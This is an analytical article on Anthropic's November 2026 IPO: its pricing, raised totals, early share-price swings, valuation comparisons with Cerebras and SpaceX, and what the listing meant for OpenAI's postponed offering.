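Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 2 November, still left the price blank. Anthropic marketed the shares at $70 to $78 and set the offer price at $83 on 18 November, according to Compton's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range* (2026). Under the 15-day rule, the roadshow could not begin before 10 November, so it lasted nine days at most. Anthropic also increased the offering from a planned 825 million shares to 980 million, according to CNBC, as cited in The Munich Eye's *Anthropic Closes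 Up 17% on Debut After Record $81.3 Billion IPO*.

Anthropic set its final price 12% above the middle of its range and sold 19% more shares than planned, compared with 54% and 7% for Cerebras. As a result, Anthropic raised a third more money than it would have by selling the planned number of shares at the middle of the range.

Anthropic's offer price was above its range, which suggests strong demand, but at a valuation about a quarter below the roughly $2 trillion that people had earlier expected. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) reported that the range implied a fully diluted value of roughly $1.3 trillion to $1.4 trillion, and that the offer price implied about $1.5 trillion.

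News reports gave several totals for the money raised:

- $81.3 billion from the 980 million shares in the main offering, of which Anthropic (2026) sold 956 million and existing shareholders sold the rest;
- $93.5 billion including the 147 million over-allotment shares;
- $119.5 billion including another $26.0 billion from seven technology companies, which Anthropic (2026) names as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC.

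Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, puts the total raised at $107 billion, which includes $26.0 billion from the seven companies but leaves out the over-allotment. These companies bought non-voting shares at the offer price in a private sale. All of them make chips or sell computing power, so they profit when AI developers spend more. Their investment is therefore weaker evidence of what ordinary investors thought of Anthropic than the $93.5 billion raised in the IPO.

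### Anthropic shares from 19 November to 4 December

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, and reached $114.99, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). They closed at $97.17, up 17% from the offer price. Buyers at the opening price had lost 13% by the close. The shares sold in the main offering were worth $13.9 billion more at the closing price than at the offer price, a gain close to SpaceX's $14.4 billion.

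Reports differed on Anthropic's value at the close. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), an Associated Press story, put it at roughly $1.75 trillion, while *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) put it at $1.3 trillion. At $97.17 a share, these values imply about 18 billion and 13.4 billion shares. The larger number is probably the fully diluted count and the smaller one the shares already issued, as with the two values for Cerebras in May.

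Cerebras had debuted on a day when the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite set records. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose while US indexes fell to seven-month lows. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) added that investors were worried about the debt behind new data centres and had been further unsettled by the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive a week earlier. Anthropic's first-day gain was smaller than Cerebras's but in one respect more impressive, because it came without the help of a rising market.

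The gain disappeared within a week. By Thanksgiving, 26 November, Anthropic's shares had slipped below $83, to about $82. Cerebras shares had taken almost six weeks to fall below their offer price. EconoTimes pointed out that by Thanksgiving the banks no longer needed to buy Anthropic shares on the exchange, because they had exercised their whole over-allotment option by 20 November.

The shares recovered just as fast, passing $110 on 1 December. Pejic attributed this to their inclusion in a large-company index run by the data firm MSCI and to news of Anthropic's findings in cryptography. They later reached $123.20, according to Terrats, and by 4 December stood at roughly $120, about 45% above the offer price (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*).

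At that price the fully diluted value was about $2.2 trillion, more than the original target. Judged by the market price, the offer price looked far too low on 19 November, slightly too high a week later and far too low again by 4 December. Terrats, whose company builds products on Anthropic's models, argued that two weeks was too short to judge. He acknowledged that 11 of the 15 largest US IPOs since 2006 were below their offer price after a year.

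### Cerebras, SpaceX and Anthropic compared

The table uses each company's latest quarterly revenue multiplied by four. Comparing annual revenue would be misleading because Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year before. For Cerebras and SpaceX at the time of their IPOs, the latest quarter is the first of 2026. All values count only issued shares.

| | Cerebras | SpaceX | Anthropic |
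|---|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | 14 May | 12 June | 19 November |
| Money raised | $5.55 billion | $75 billion | $81.3 billion |
| With the over-allotment | $6.4 billion | $86 billion | $93.5 billion |
| Part of the company sold, without the over-allotment | 14% | 4% | about 7% |
| Value at the offer price | $39.8 billion | $1.77 trillion | about $1.1 trillion |
| Value divided by annualised revenue, at the offer price | 51 | 94 | about 16 |
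| The same in mid-November | about 26 | about 33 | about 19 |
| First-day return | 68% | 19% | 17% |
| Latest price compared with the offer price | −32% (1 December) | about +10% (19 November) | about +45% (4 December) |
| Latest price compared with the first trade | −64% | about −1% | about +8% |

The mid-November figures use Cerebras's share price of about $98 on 12 November, the $1.95 trillion valuation that the Associated Press gave for SpaceX on 19 November, and Anthropic's first closing price. SpaceX's latest price is an estimate based on that valuation.

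Cerebras had by far the largest first-day return and the worst performance since then. SpaceX and Anthropic had similar first-day returns, even though investors paid almost six times as much for each dollar of SpaceX's revenue.

### How Anthropic raised a record sum while Cerebras shares languished

The valuations in the table explain much of the apparent contradiction. Investors were still buying shares in AI companies in November, but they were paying much less for each dollar of revenue than in May and June. Cerebras's price-to-revenue multiple fell to about 26 because its share price dropped, while SpaceX's fell to about 33 mainly because its quarterly revenue tripled. Anthropic sold its shares at about 16 times revenue, so its buyers did not need prices to stay as high as in May.

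Anthropic had also accepted its discount before the sale, selling at a valuation a quarter below the $2 trillion people had expected. Cerebras had raised its price as orders came in, and its shareholders took the loss afterwards. The fall in Cerebras's share price did not mean that investors would refuse to buy another AI company at a lower valuation.

Growth mattered as well. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter alone, while Cerebras's core revenue rose by 10%. In *Wall Street still can't price AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a report on a 7 December panel discussion, Nizar Tarhuni of PitchBook explained why growth affects the price. Many AI companies may still be losing money in their sixth year, so most of their estimated value comes from profits more than a decade away. He thought investors found this very hard to accept while the technology was changing so fast. In Lichtenberg's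 summary, Anthropic "gets a pass" because it combines a start-up's growth with enormous size, so investors can base more of its value on the next two or three years.

Distant profits also lose more value when investors become nervous. If investors want a return of 10% a year, a dollar of profit two years away is worth 83 cents today, and a dollar 13 years away is worth 29 cents. If they then want 12%, the nearer dollar loses about 4% of its value and the more distant one loses 21%. A company whose profits lie mostly in the distant future can therefore lose a fifth of its value without any bad news about the company.

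The shortage of computing power was supposed to help Cerebras, which sells it, but pushed Anthropic, which buys it, into an operating loss. On those facts alone, Cerebras should have done better than Anthropic, but investors evidently cared more about the price they were paying and whether customers were already spending money.

### What investors used as their guide by November

Few people seem to have treated Cerebras as a guide to Anthropic. The BBC called Anthropic the first purely AI-focused company to offer shares to the public, according to Inquisitr, and Tangermann described the listing similarly. Cerebras makes almost nothing but AI processors and had listed six months earlier, so these reporters must have put chipmakers in a different category. The Associated Press more precisely called Anthropic the first major AI laboratory to list.

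The usual comparison was with SpaceX, mostly because of its size. Tangermann thought the comparison was difficult because SpaceX already had a successful rocket business. Anthropic's prospectus contained results for three quarters of 2026, which gave investors a better guide to the price than either Cerebras or SpaceX. Ashley MacNeill, who spent 12 years taking technology companies public at Morgan Stanley and now works at the investment firm Vista Equity Partners, told the December panel that a successful IPO depends above all on a predictable business.

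Jill Chase of CapitalG, the growth fund of Google's parent company, said that before November investors had been "focused on semis and hyperscalers", meaning chipmakers and the largest cloud companies, and were "sort of guessing about the rest". Cerebras is a chipmaker, but it is much smaller than Nvidia, which had far more influence on how investors saw the industry. Chase also called Anthropic's listing a favour to investors everywhere, though Google had just bought some of the shares, which gave her a reason to be enthusiastic.

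MacNeill was less impressed, complaining that a company that presents itself as one that will cure cancer "can't figure out how to price its IPO". The week's trading partly supported her complaint, but the banks had more information than Cerebras's debut could have given them and still could not predict a share price that moved by more than 40% in two weeks.

Anthropic quickly became the reference point for other AI companies. *Anthropic set to begin trading any moment* (Nolan, 2026) presented its debut as a stress test of investors' belief in the AI boom, which suggests that neither Cerebras's debut nor SpaceX's had settled the question. The next day, *Anthropic is now AI's bellwether* (Garfinkle, 2026) gave Anthropic the bellwether role that many people had given Cerebras in May. By December, the Financial Times was reporting that Anthropic's lower valuation weighed on investors considering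 OpenAI.

### Whether OpenAI's delay counts against the optimists

Rick Heitzmann predicted in May that the Cerebras debut would encourage other companies to list, but OpenAI postponed its offering. The postponement is weaker evidence against his prediction than it looks, because a closed market would have stopped Anthropic too, and Anthropic sold more shares than planned at a price above its range. SpaceX and Anthropic together raised $156 billion before their over-allotments, slightly more than the $150 billion that The Next Web had expected all three companies to seek.

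Analysts had also given OpenAI only about a one-in-three chance of listing in 2026, so a delay was already the more likely outcome. An observer in May might have thought there was a 50% chance that demand for AI shares was strong and would last. The same observer might have put OpenAI's chance of listing in 2026 at 40% if demand was strong and 27% if it was weak, which averages about a third. By Bayes' rule, the delay should lower the observer's estimate of strong demand only from 50% to 45%.

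The same analysts gave Anthropic an even chance of listing. If that chance was 60% with strong demand and 40% with weak demand, a listing would raise the estimated probability of strong demand back to 55%. These probabilities are only illustrative, and OpenAI's postponement and Anthropic's listing were not fully independent, because OpenAI may have preferred to let Anthropic go first.

The delay counts more against the idea that investors would buy anything connected with AI. Sam Lessin had grouped OpenAI with SpaceX and Anthropic as the companies everyone cared about. Yet OpenAI, the best-known AI developer, could not quickly fill a private round a quarter the size of Anthropic's main offering.

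The price OpenAI was asking explains that better than a shortage of money does. A shortage would fit the June warning about two large AI offerings at once, but it is a poor explanation because OpenAI still needed only about $9 billion, less than a tenth of what Anthropic raised in its IPO. OpenAI's valuation of $1.25 trillion was about 31 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Anthropic's fully diluted value at the offer price was about 22 times its own, and its losses were far smaller. Investors could buy the stronger company at a lower multiple of revenue, and could sell its shares whenever the market was open.

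Pejic argued that Anthropic's listing had left OpenAI in a "down-round trap", in which an IPO would value it below what private investors had recently paid. He thought that only a wild, lasting rally in Anthropic's shares would have shown that the market could bear a second and riskier AI offering. But by the time his article appeared on 4 December, those shares had risen by almost half in about a week. The new price valued Anthropic at about 32 times its annualised revenue, almost the same multiple as OpenAI was asking for. If that price holds, OpenAI's valuation will look less unreasonable, but the company will still have to explain its slower sales and much larger losses to investors in 2027.
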